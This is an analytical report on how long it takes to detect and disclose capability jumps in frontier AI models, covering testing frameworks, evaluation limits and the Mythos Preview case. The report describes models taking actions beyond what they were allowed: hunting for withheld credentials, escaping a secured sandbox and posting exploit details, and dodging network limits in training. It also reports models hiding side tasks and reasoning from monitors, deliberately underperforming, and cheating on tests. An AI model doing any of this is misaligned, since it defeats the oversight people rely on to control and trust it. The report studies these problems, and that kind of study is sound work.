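It is no easier to say when the government acted. About a week before the announcement, Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly discussed AI safety by phone with the heads of large technology companies, according to heise online's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. By 16 April the White House was negotiating with Anthropic over using the model inside the federal government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). If only a restriction counts as acting, the government acted in June, but it was then responding to the model's successors, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Anthropic Lacks Emotional Intelligence* (Uren, 2026) notes that these came out early in the week and were gone by Friday. Reported concerns about Chinese access and a call from Amazon's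 chief executive had prompted the government to step in, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

### Choosing the pair of dates

The same jump came to light in hours, weeks or months, depending on the dates one picks. Graham's team took hours to realise that the model was different. The public learned of it 30 days after Anthropic's staff began using it widely, and the official announcement came after 42 days. METR's result appeared after 73 days. Members of the public couldn't use a model of this class until 105 days after wide internal use began, and 63 days after the announcement.

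None of these figures measures the detection delay. Graham started counting when his team got the model, so "hours" measures how fast skilled testers can work once they have access. An earlier snapshot could have had much of the hacking skill well before then. The 30 and 42 days are closer to disclosure delays, though the true delays could be somewhat longer or shorter because nobody outside Anthropic knows when its staff first had evidence of the skill.

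This is why people can agree on nearly all the facts and still disagree about how quickly jumps come to light. Someone who thinks developers notice jumps quickly can cite Graham, and someone who thinks the public finds out too late can cite the six weeks before the system card.

A dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, shows that whether a disclosure is late can depend on which event starts the countdown. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* examines version 3.0 of the policy. If Anthropic determined that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, it had 30 days to publish a discussion of how the model changed its risk assessment. It published that discussion on 7 April, which was 12 days late if the 30 days began with internal use.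 But under the policy they began with Anthropic's determination, and the policy set no deadline for making one, so publication would have been on time if the determination came after 8 March.

The writer was unsure of that charge and thought another was stronger. The policy also required a discussion when Anthropic "publicly" deployed a significantly more capable model. By 7 April, many of its launch partners had already been using Mythos Preview for several weeks. The writer argued that giving it to them was a public deployment, or at least that there was no principled way to count the later release to 40 more organisations but not the earlier one. A commenter replied that "public deployment" naturally means that ordinary members of the public can use the model, and they couldn't. Some dates are unknown, such as when the 40 organisations got access, but the argument is mostly about which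 event should count as public deployment.

The post also includes an analysis by another model, Claude Opus 4.6, which quotes Anthropic as conceding that it "was not aware of the level of risk that the model posed" when it first deployed Mythos Preview internally. If the quotation is accurate, insiders were using the model before Anthropic understood how risky it was. The concession concerns the risk of the model misbehaving, so it doesn't show when Anthropic understood the model's hacking skill.

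Specifying the start and end dates won't settle every disagreement. David Sacks, a White House AI adviser, wrote that a growing number of people were wondering whether Anthropic was the industry's "boy who cried wolf". He was questioning whether the threat was real, which doesn't depend on the start date.

### Hard cases

Suppose a tester sees a model do something remarkable once and can't get it to happen again. Whether she has evidence depends mostly on whether she can check the result. Over 1,000 runs, Mythos Preview found several flaws in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, including one that let an attacker crash a machine remotely, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*. For illustration, suppose that a model finds a particular flaw with probability p = 0.001 on each run. If the runs are independent, the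 chance of n repeats all failing is

(1 − p)^n

Suppose a model finds a software flaw in one run out of a thousand, and a tester happens to see that success. If she repeats the run 20 times, there is about a 98% chance that every repeat will fail. She would need roughly 3,000 repeats for a 95% chance of seeing another success. Twenty failures are therefore almost no reason to doubt the first success, and if she can use the flaw to crash a test machine, she doesn't need to wait for a second one. The detection delay ends with that check. The success rate can be estimated later, once someone has done enough runs. An ability that appears once in a thousand runs still counts as a capability if someone can afford a thousand runs and recognise the one that worked.

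A success that luck could explain is at most a hint of a capability. For example, a model with no special ability will correctly guess ten coin tosses in a row about once in 1,024 attempts. If a better test later confirms an ability, the first evidence dates from that test, even if people wish they had followed up the hint.

Another awkward case is evidence in a log that nobody reads. The US congressman Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive about three cybersecurity incidents that Anthropic's models had caused in evaluations. He wrote that, by the company's own account, the earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began reviewing its transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

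If a company holds evidence as soon as its computers record it, those three months were part of the disclosure delay, and Anthropic appears to have withheld something it knew. If someone has to read the record first, those months were part of the detection delay, and the problem was that nobody had looked. The second description fits Casar's account better, which is why the definition of detection delay refers to a person. It also places the delay at a stage the developer could have shortened by reading the logs sooner.

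Casar cites OpenAI's acknowledgement that an internal team saw the company's models communicating without authorisation as early as late May, but that nobody escalated the significance of this. The detection delay for that behaviour was over by then, because people had evidence of it. The delay that followed was in understanding what the evidence meant.

The same rule applies to outsiders. Anthropic's draft announcement was in a public data store before 26 March, where in principle anyone could have read it. The security researchers who found it learned of the model when they read it, and the wider public learned of it when *Fortune* published its report.

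Hobbyists can also know about a capability before the developer does. Suppose some chess fans discover that a released model plays like a master if they describe the board in an unusual notation, and they mention this only in their own chat group. The detection delay is over because the fans have evidence, but the developer and everyone else still don't know. "Outsider" therefore has to mean anyone outside the group that first had the evidence, which can include the company that built the model.

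Attackers, like the chess fans, can learn what a model can do before its developer does, and they have a stronger motive for secrecy. Late in 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its models to hack roughly 30 organisations, with AI handling 80–90% of the tactical operations, according to Axios. Anthropic detected the campaign while it was under way, then spent ten days investigating, banning accounts and notifying victims, as Nolan recounts. The attackers presumably knew before Anthropic did how much of the work the model could do, and they had no reason to tell anyone, so Anthropic found out only by detecting the campaign.

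Measuring the detection delay also requires deciding when the capability began to exist. In the chess example, anyone could have typed the unusual notation on the day the model came out, so if the fans discovered the trick a year later, the delay was at least a year. If the trick had required software that nobody could have built at the time, it would be more reasonable to measure the delay from when that software became feasible. If people could have built the software but it would have been slow or expensive, two careful people might date the same capability months apart.

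## How test frequency and test quality set the delay

Even when nobody knows exactly when a capability arose, we can work out how long a given testing routine would take to catch a similar one. The delay depends heavily on how often testers run their tests and how much of a model's real ability the tests bring out. A weak test run every week can miss a capability for months, and so can an excellent test run once a year.

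### A model of imperfect tests

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) modeled this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. Testing an AI in their model is a bit like measuring how high a toddler can reach by hanging bells on a wall at many heights. Some bells stick, so the toddler may touch one without ringing it. The highest bell that rings marks a height he can reach, but he may be able to reach higher. The size of that gap depends on how many bells hang near the top of his reach and how often they stick.

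In their model, Bova and colleagues assume that testers can rank their tests on a single scale, y, by the severity of the danger each one can detect. The "test sensitivity", r(y), is the rate at which tests around level y detect a system that can reach that level. A test for a danger beyond the system's true level always comes back negative, so the model has no false alarms. The testers estimate the system's level as the highest level at which any test came back positive.

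If the system's true level is y, the chance that the estimate is x or lower is the chance that no test between x and y detected anything:

P(estimate ≤ x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from x to y

If the tests are equally sensitive at every level, so that r(y) is a constant k, the chance that the estimate is more than g units too low is exp(−k·g). The estimate is more than one unit too low about 14% of the time when k = 2 and about 61% of the time when k = 0.5.

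Bova and colleagues measure the quality of testing in two main ways:

bias = (average estimate) − (true level)

lag = average time from the system crossing a danger threshold to the estimate crossing it

The bias is how much testers underrate the system. With constant sensitivity, it soon settles at about 1/k units. The lag is how late testers would report that the system had crossed a level they had judged too dangerous. It counts only the crossings that the tests eventually catch, so the model also gives the chance that the tests miss a crossing entirely.

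In the worked examples, the scale runs from 0 to 10, the threshold is at 5 and the system gains one unit per time step. The strong tests are four times as sensitive as the weak ones, and the published results fit values of k of about 2 and 0.5. Lags are in time steps:

| Set-up | Strong tests: chance of never noticing | Strong tests: lag | Weak tests: chance of never noticing | Weak tests: lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
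| Equal sensitivity at every level | almost none | 0.5 | just under 10% | 1.5 |
| Sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6 | about 10% | just under 0.5 | about 40% | 1.27 |
| Same drop, with the threshold set above it | over 80% | about 1 | over 80% | about 1 |

The weak tests' lag fell from 1.5 to 1.27 when the testing got worse, because late detections became rarer and most of the crossings still caught were caught early. Any collection of real cases is distorted in the same way. It leaves out jumps that haven't come to light yet, so an average delay taken from known cases is probably too short.

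The delay depends on which capability levels the good tests cover. When Bova and colleagues put nearly all the sensitivity above level 6, beyond the threshold, the lag grew by about one step. The testers badly underrated the system all the way up to the threshold, so they would have had little warning that it was close. Testing only near the current frontier lets errors accumulate, because testers choose their next tests using past estimates, which are already too low. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the frontier and tests beyond the threshold.

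Tests can also become less accurate over time. In their simulation of competing companies, spending on new tests starts high and falls as the rewards for releasing quickly grow. The early tests keep the estimates accurate for a while, but then systems outgrow them and the estimates become heavily biased just past the threshold. Outsiders who had watched years of accurate estimates would have little reason to suspect a change. If developers take fewer, larger steps, testers also get fewer chances to learn how danger rises with general ability. And a short lag doesn't help much if staff facing a deadline dismiss the warning as a false alarm.

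The model leaves out false alarms, which real tests do give, and puts all dangers on one scale, though a system may be excellent at hacking and poor at chemistry. Bova and colleagues list deliberate underperformance by a model as a barrier to testing but don't model it in detail. They also acknowledge that nobody can yet read r(y) off real evaluations. They found that the pass rates reported for METR's software tasks and for tests of deceptive behaviour by Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, don't translate into sensitivities. So the model is better for comparing testing strategies than for predicting a company's delay in months. It also measures time in steps of AI progress and barely covers test intervals or how long results take to report.

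### Putting the delay in months

The calculation below is an illustration that adds the calendar. It does not come from Bova and colleagues or any other published source. Suppose a model's ability doubles every D months, tests show a fraction f of the true ability, testers run them every T months, and the results take R months to reach whoever needs them. Then

mean delay = D × log2(1/f) + T/2 + R

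If the danger threshold is a time horizon of four hours and f is 0.5, the tests show two hours on the day the true horizon reaches four. They won't show four until the true horizon reaches eight, which takes one more doubling, or D months. In general, this elicitation shortfall takes log2(1/f) doublings to make up. The next test could then be due at once or nearly T months away, so the average wait is T/2. The detection delay is roughly the time to make up the shortfall plus this wait. Reporting then adds R, the disclosure delay to whoever receives the report.

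Let D be four months, close to the rate that AISI calculated for METR's software horizons. Let f be 0.5, with tests every three months and results after one month. The mean delay is then 6.5 months. Here is how it changes if one thing changes at a time:

| Case | Elicitation shortfall | Wait for next test | Reporting | Mean delay | Ability when noticed, as a multiple of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
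| D = 4, f = 0.5, T = 3, R = 1 | 4.0 months | 1.5 | 1.0 | 6.5 months | 3.1 |
| Better elicitation (f = 0.8) | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| Monthly tests (T = 1) | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 2.6 |
| Slower progress (D = 8) | 8.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 10.5 | 2.5 |
| Faster progress (D = 2) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 4.8 |

The last column assumes a delay of average length. In the starting case, the elicitation shortfall accounts for more than half of the delay. Raising f to 0.8 shortens the delay by 2.7 months, while tripling the frequency of tests shortens it by one month. Even daily tests would leave a delay of about five months. The wait for the next test adds more to the delay than the shortfall does only if f is above about 0.77. What people get out of models after release suggests how often f is likely to be that high.

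Faster progress shortens the delay in months, because the true ability makes up the shortfall sooner. But testing intervals and reporting times depend on staff and don't shrink by themselves, so ability grows further before discovery. A government that measured the delay only in months would therefore think its warning system was improving. When the doubling time falls from eight months to two, the mean delay falls from 10.5 months to 4.5, but the ability at discovery rises from 2.5 to 4.8 times the threshold.

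A developer that knows its tests fall short can set a lower alarm level. If f is 0.5, setting the alarm at half the danger level removes the shortfall from the formula. This causes more false alarms if f is higher than the developer thought.

The formula assumes steady growth, so it describes jumps badly. Suppose a new model jumps from below the threshold to three times the threshold. With f = 0.5, the tests show 1.5 times the threshold, so the first test catches it and the mean delay is 2.5 months. If the model had jumped to 1.5 times the threshold, the tests would show 0.75, and the capability would have to grow for another 1.7 months before a test could catch it. The wait for the next test would add to that delay. Other things equal, large jumps should come to light sooner than small ones. This may be part of why Logan Graham's team at Anthropic noticed within hours that its new model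 was different.

The formula also assumes that f stays constant and that the timing of tests is unrelated to the timing of gains. If a test saturates, f falls as the model improves, and a test whose ceiling is below the threshold never detects the crossing. Developers tend to test new models when they are ready, just after ability has changed, so the wait can be much shorter than T/2. It can be longer if the gain comes from a new scaffold for an old model that nobody is due to test.

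Reporting can take much less than a month. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described evaluations of the upcoming Astra model from "the past few days". The company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability. By its definition, a model at that level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published 25 days later, reported that further tests had convinced the company that Astra met the threshold. R was therefore a few days for the the initial finding that Critical ability could not be ruled out, and several weeks for the confirmation.

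### Anthropic's testing schedule

Anthropic once committed to a fixed T, the interval between full assessments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy originally set T at three months, and in October 2024 the company lengthened it to six. According to Anthropic's (2026) update log for the policy, the company's latest tests at the time had finished three days late, and the delay had let staff improve their elicitation. Some tests had also lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of badly underestimating its models was low, but it wanted to avoid rushed work.

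This change traded test frequency for quality. Under the formula, going from three months to six between tests adds 1.5 months to the average wait. To make up for that, f has to rise from 0.5 to about 0.58 if the doubling time is seven months, the rate METR had measured up to early 2025. It has to rise to about 0.65 if the doubling time is four months, and to about 0.84 if it is two months. So Anthropic's reasoning was plausible in 2024, but the same trade gets harder to justify as progress speeds up.

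The same revision dropped a safety margin. The old policy had called for a sixfold buffer in "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as extra computing power. Anthropic explained that the science of evaluations wasn't mature enough to determine precisely how large a buffer it needed. This is fair, but a developer needs a margin more when it is unsure how far its tests fall short.

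Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until February 2026, had two triggers for a full assessment. One was a model at least four times ahead of the last fully assessed model in effective compute, as shown by automated tests in risky areas. The other was six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other elicitation methods, including better scaffolds. Anthropic measured these in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate their effect. If a scaffold published in the first week doubled what a model could do, the policy did not require a new assessment until the six months were up, although a designated officer could order one. The policy had no formal threshold for hacking, and Anthropic promised only to test for it before or after release.

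Version 3.0 replaced this arrangement on 24 February 2026, the same day that Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview widely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, requires the company to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its public models and some internal ones. These reports must include evaluations, but the policy sets no interval or compute trigger for running them, and no separate trigger for new scaffolds. Internal models are covered only if Anthropic determines that they could pose significantly greater risks of certain kinds. At a minimum, this includes any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

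The July update also let each report describe the company as it stood up to 30 days before publication. If a capability appears in a public model the day after that cut-off, and the next report comes six months after the previous one, the capability might not appear in a scheduled report for about seven months. A system card for a new release, or one of the separate analyses that Anthropic promises for some models, could disclose it sooner.

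### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is more flexible about the timing of risk assessment, which "may take place throughout" a model's life, including after release. The framework lists post-release monitoring as a source, so evidence of a better scaffold could inform an assessment, but "may" does not require OpenAI to run one.

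According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, after its agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and early tests had raised concerns about Astra. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company was evaluating models and safeguards at each of three stages (research, employee use and customer release) and requiring a safety review before a model moved to the next. It had also argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a developer could find a capability in an early snapshot, possibly months before a review at release.

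OpenAI has also added something close to continuous testing. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. It requires this monitoring when models at least as capable as its Sol model undergo reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools. So for behaviour, both the wait and the reporting time are close to zero. But monitoring catches only what a model does, so it would miss the ability to break into a bank in a model that has never had a reason to try. The system also uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the activity it watches, which gives a company under pressure a reason to reduce monitoring.

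Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, had numerical triggers like Anthropic's. The company aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and for every three months of fine-tuning progress.

### How outsiders grade the frameworks

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi wrote that Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 of the policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post giving its writer's personal views, had already answered this sort of complaint by arguing that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't make similar ones. Both points can be true, since people make plans around a promise even if the company may withdraw it. Outsiders did lose a date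 after which they could say that a test was overdue.

AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the 2025 version clearly better than the old one but "underspecified and totally inadequate", especially on the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes.

The broadest grading, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched the best competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of these companies could improve a lot by copying each other. The gradings predate Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, but Stelling and colleagues had already found that some companies had weakened commitments without clearly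 explaining why. They also noted that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. A company might reasonably promise less to reduce that risk.

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody had yet identified. This is probably the frameworks' most serious gap for unexpected capabilities. In the formula, f is zero for any ability that isn't on a company's list, so the delay is infinite unless somebody finds the ability by chance.

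Low grades don't prove that testing is poor, because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down rather than what they did. Companies can do more than they promise. For example, Anthropic ran its automated weapons tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview, which is more than its current policy requires.

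## Abilities found by testing after training

Developers and outside groups mostly expect planned tests on a finished or nearly finished model to reveal any unexpected abilities. How soon they find one depends on which version they test, what their tests can measure and how much time they have. Anthropic's work on Claude Mythos Preview shows how a developer schedules fast and slow tests while a model is still changing.

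### How Anthropic tested Mythos Preview

For its automated weapons-related tests, Anthropic reported the highest score from any snapshot, with or without safeguards. This can overstate the model's ability if one snapshot scored high by chance, but overestimating a dangerous skill is safer than underestimating it. The testers also gave the model tools and a scaffold, looked at where it failed, and rewrote their prompts to fix the failures.

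Some of these tests are quick even when they compare the model with specialists. Dyno Therapeutics had already given an unpublished RNA sequence design task to 57 people working in machine learning for biology, who were told to spend two to three hours on it. Mythos Preview got eight attempts with a two-hour limit on tool use, and its average score put it in the top quarter of the human group.

Tests that involve people take longer. More than a dozen specialists, including virologists and biosecurity researchers, tested how much the model would help someone planning a catastrophic attack and rated its help from 0 to 4. The median rating was 2, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. Two biology experts gave it a 3 and nobody gave it a 4. In a separate uplift trial, 12 biologists used the model to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, with 16 working hours each over three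 days. Graders counted how many of 18 possible fatal errors each protocol contained. The group averaged 4.3, compared with 6.6 for ten people who had used Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable. Recruiting the biologists and grading their work adds to the three days, so a trial like this probably takes weeks.

This is why the specialists and biologists worked with an earlier snapshot, which Anthropic judged from automated scores to be about as capable as the released model. That comparison is only as reliable as the automated tests. On one long virology task the model scored 0.94 out of 1, which leaves little room for a considerably better snapshot to score higher. Other tests left more room, so the comparison had some value, but it could easily have missed a late gain in an ability that only an expert can draw out.

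### The 24-hour review

Anthropic used to let staff use a model snapshot as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. With Mythos Preview, it kept the first usable version out of its internal coding tools for 24 hours and restricted it to a small group. Meanwhile, a team of alignment, interpretability and security staff ran about a dozen light assessments in parallel. They scaled up an automated audit of the model's behaviour, replayed a week of real requests from Anthropic's staff, and had security specialists try to get the model to steal its own parameters. Research leaders read the findings before allowing wide internal use.

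The review found no sign of coherent hidden goals, but it found that the snapshot was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing. The snapshot could also do much more reasoning without writing it down, so staff who read its written reasoning would see less of what led to its actions.

Monitoring of the model's use over the following weeks revealed a few dozen significant incidents. Earlier versions searched computer memory for passwords and other credentials that staff had deliberately withheld, and in several cases found them. One version, asked to stop a single evaluation job, stopped everyone's similar jobs. In a behavioural test, a simulated user told a version already in internal use to break out of a secured computer and message the researcher in charge. It succeeded, getting broad internet access through a multi-step exploit, and the researcher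 found out from an unexpected email. The model also posted details of the exploit on obscure public websites, which nobody had asked for.

Anthropic gave several reasons for the gap. The worst behaviour came up in long sessions on networked computers, which its automated auditor can't easily simulate. A small test group also can't give the model as much variety of work as a whole company can, and with only one day to test, the team focused on the most blatant failures. The behaviour was also rare, with attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses and clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million coding transcripts. A team that checks 10,000 transcripts has about a 63% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one of every 10,000, and about a 1% chance of seeing one that occurs in one of every million.

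Training had already produced some evidence, though. Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts from reinforcement learning and found that the model occasionally got around network restrictions to download data that let it skip the assigned work. It tried this in about 0.05% of training episodes, or at least a hundred or so in the sample, and succeeded in about 0.01%. It used the same technique as in the later breakout. Anthropic was somewhat concerned about this behaviour but couldn't tell how it would carry over to real use. For this skill, working out what the evidence meant may have been the slow part.

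IST concluded from the episode that testing before deployment is necessary but can't be the main means of control, and that developers should rely more on staged deployment and live monitoring. This seems right for rare behaviour but is less clear for abilities, because the review mainly examined whether the model would turn against the company, while a separate set of tests measured what it could do. A model's ability to write a working exploit can show up in an afternoon if someone asks it for one. Anthropic plans to keep the review and to rehearse it on earlier snapshots.

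### The case that testing catches surprises within weeks

Someone who trusts testing could argue like this:

1. The testers have a test that covers the ability.
2. Their elicitation is good enough to bring out most of it.
3. The test is not saturated, so a stronger model gets a visibly higher score.
4. The testers have the time and access to run the test properly.
5. Therefore a surprising ability will show up within about as long as the tests take, which is days for automated tests and weeks for expert ones.

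The conclusion follows if all four premises hold. Each can fail, but they seem to have held well enough for Mythos Preview's hacking skill. Anthropic had teams looking for that skill, and the model was so far ahead of its predecessor that even imperfect tests could show the difference.

### Coverage

A test can nominally cover a skill but leave out conditions that matter. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* acknowledges that the UK institute's network ranges have no active defenders and don't penalize a model for setting off alarms. A high score there shows that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks, but not whether it could get past a bank's security team.

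A failed test can also mislead. The first Mythos Preview snapshot that AISI tested could not finish Cooling Tower, a range built around operational technology, the kind of system that controls industrial equipment. It got stuck in the part of the range made up of ordinary office computers, so the result showed very little about how well it could attack industrial systems.

### Elicitation

One of Anthropic's automated research tasks is to make a piece of code run as fast as possible. Anthropic counts a 200-fold speedup as equal to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup as equal to 40 hours. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the standard scaffold (the software around the model), which is short of the eight-hour mark, and 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, which is past the 40-hour mark. Mythos Preview reached 399-fold with the standard scaffold, so changing the scaffold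 made about as much difference as moving to a new model. These figures are best results rather than averages, so luck may have played a part.

Odd details of a test can also lower a model's score. Anthropic asked its models to build attacks on the Firefox browser from a set of known crashes, two of which were by far the most useful. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, did better when the testers removed those two. From a few transcripts, Anthropic guessed that Sonnet recognised them as the best candidates, couldn't turn them into working attacks, and explored the rest properly only when they were gone. Someone who ran only the first version would have underrated Sonnet.

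Testing after training assumes that the model performs as well as it can. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without being detected.

### Saturation

Anthropic used to rule out dangerous capabilities with its suite of research tasks, because a model that failed them probably lacked skills it would need to greatly speed up AI research. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, beat the suite's top human thresholds. It passed the eight-hour mark on every task without a maximum score and the 40-hour mark on two-thirds of them. Anthropic therefore no longer treats the suite as evidence that a model is below the dangerous level, and publishes the scores only for comparison with older models.

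Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench hacking challenges that Anthropic ran, on all ten attempts, so those challenges can't measure further improvement. It scored about 16 hours on METR's time-horizon tasks, which become unreliable above that level.

A saturated test still shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold if that threshold is below the test's ceiling. But testers can't tell how far past the threshold the model is, or whether the next model is a small improvement or a huge one.

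Anthropic had to use less precise evidence to judge Mythos Preview's research ability. It tracked a general index built from hundreds of tests and found that progress had recently become between 1.86 and 4.3 times faster, depending on where it split the trend. But few of the tests were hard enough to measure the model's ability well, so its score was very uncertain. Anthropic also surveyed 18 employees. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought it had an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its scaffold. The company relied mostly on its day-to-day experience with the model, which it said did not suggest that the model could replace its researchers, especially senior ones. That may well be correct, but outsiders can't check impressions formed over weeks of use.

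Saturation also makes models harder to compare, because two models that both score near 100% on a test may still differ widely in ability. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that by June 2026, sceptics were pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks. On AISI's 32-step network range, however, neither model was near the ceiling, and AISI found that GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the first Mythos Preview snapshot. That result supports the sceptics' point about that snapshot, at least on this measure.

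Good elicitation can saturate a test. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter hacking tasks, which lets it calculate a time horizon but keeps the models from doing their best. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that nobody can calculate a time horizon, and the institute learns only that they are better than the test can measure.

### Cheating and faulty tests

Even a test with room at the top can give an ambiguous result. In June 2026, METR (2026) published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. Cheating here means exploiting faults in the test, or using methods that the task forbids, to get a better score. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, but it also calculated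 the horizon in two other ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or just over four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four months, that is about 18 months of progress. No scoring rule can show which figure is closest to the truth, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly, or might have cheated because it couldn't.

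METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond other leading models in software and research, based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. The benchmark scores are useful evidence, although OpenAI supplied them. The trend is much weaker evidence here, because it can't show whether a new model has departed from it. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been a real jump in software ability, this test alone would not have revealed it.

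Testers' mistakes can also hide ability. While testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic found a bug that had limited models to 200,000 tokens of text at a time, even those that could handle a million. It reran the tests for Claude Opus 4.6, corrected the scores, and said that the changes did not affect its earlier decisions. It also found that its Cybench grader had marked some successful attempts as failures, which lowered scores. The text limit could have lowered scores too. Neither error seems to have mattered much this time, but either could have hidden part of a jump, and nobody would have had a reason to look for it while the scores seemed plausible.

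### Time and access

Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reported that some testers were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. A METR measurement takes at least one to two weeks, so a tester who gets four days can't complete one before release. Researchers also often share a single connection to the model with capped usage, so they may not have enough access to run a large test even in the days they get.

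The outside testing of Mythos Preview had similar limits. One group gave an early snapshot an unpublished machine-learning problem whose solution involved five key insights. The model found four, while Opus 4.6 had found two, and the testers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and implement those four. It missed the fifth because it lacked time and judged its own ideas poorly. In the outside hacking tests, its results were still improving when it reached the token limit. Anthropic described both sets of results as lower bounds. The results still showed that the model was a significant step up, which suggests that a rushed test can find a jump but will tend to understate its size.

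Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a hacking benchmark, built on serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, he would have to buy them on the exploit market for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. At those prices, a benchmark of 20 flaws would cost $1–2 million.

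Testers also depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that because companies grant access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side". He attributed short testing windows and limited access to this. Access varies, and OpenAI gave METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without its guardrails and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. In exchange, METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says that this changed none of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that rested on private information, so an ability that an outside tester finds quickly may still not be made public.

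Some evaluators want outside testing to begin during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, argues that a capable, misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests, so the release date is no longer the important barrier. Earlier testing would also help with abilities that people could misuse, since testers would have months instead of days. However, the model would keep changing after they tested it.

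### Retesting on the UK institute's network range

AISI's results on "The Last Ones", its 32-step range, show how a finding can go out of date. AISI estimates that the simulated attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. It completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

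The newer snapshot AISI reported on in May finished the range in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. AISI concluded that a notable jump doesn't always require a new model release.

The measured success rate doubled in a month, but some or all of the increase may be due to chance. AISI tested a new snapshot with a new set of attempts, which would have given a somewhat different result even with the old snapshot. If both snapshots were equally good and nine of the 20 attempts succeeded overall, a split at least as uneven as three against six would happen by chance about 37% of the time. For Cooling Tower, the same calculation gives about 21%, assuming the first snapshot also had ten attempts.

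The newer snapshot was probably better, since both results point the same way and more training usually makes a model stronger, but how much better is much harder to say. The token limit on the range was 100 million both times, so a larger budget doesn't seem to explain the gain. Running both snapshots at the same time under the same set-up would separate the effect of the new snapshot from the effect of retesting. Reliably telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one would take roughly 40 attempts with each snapshot. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, that could require eight billion tokens for a single range, which may be why testers run only ten attempts.

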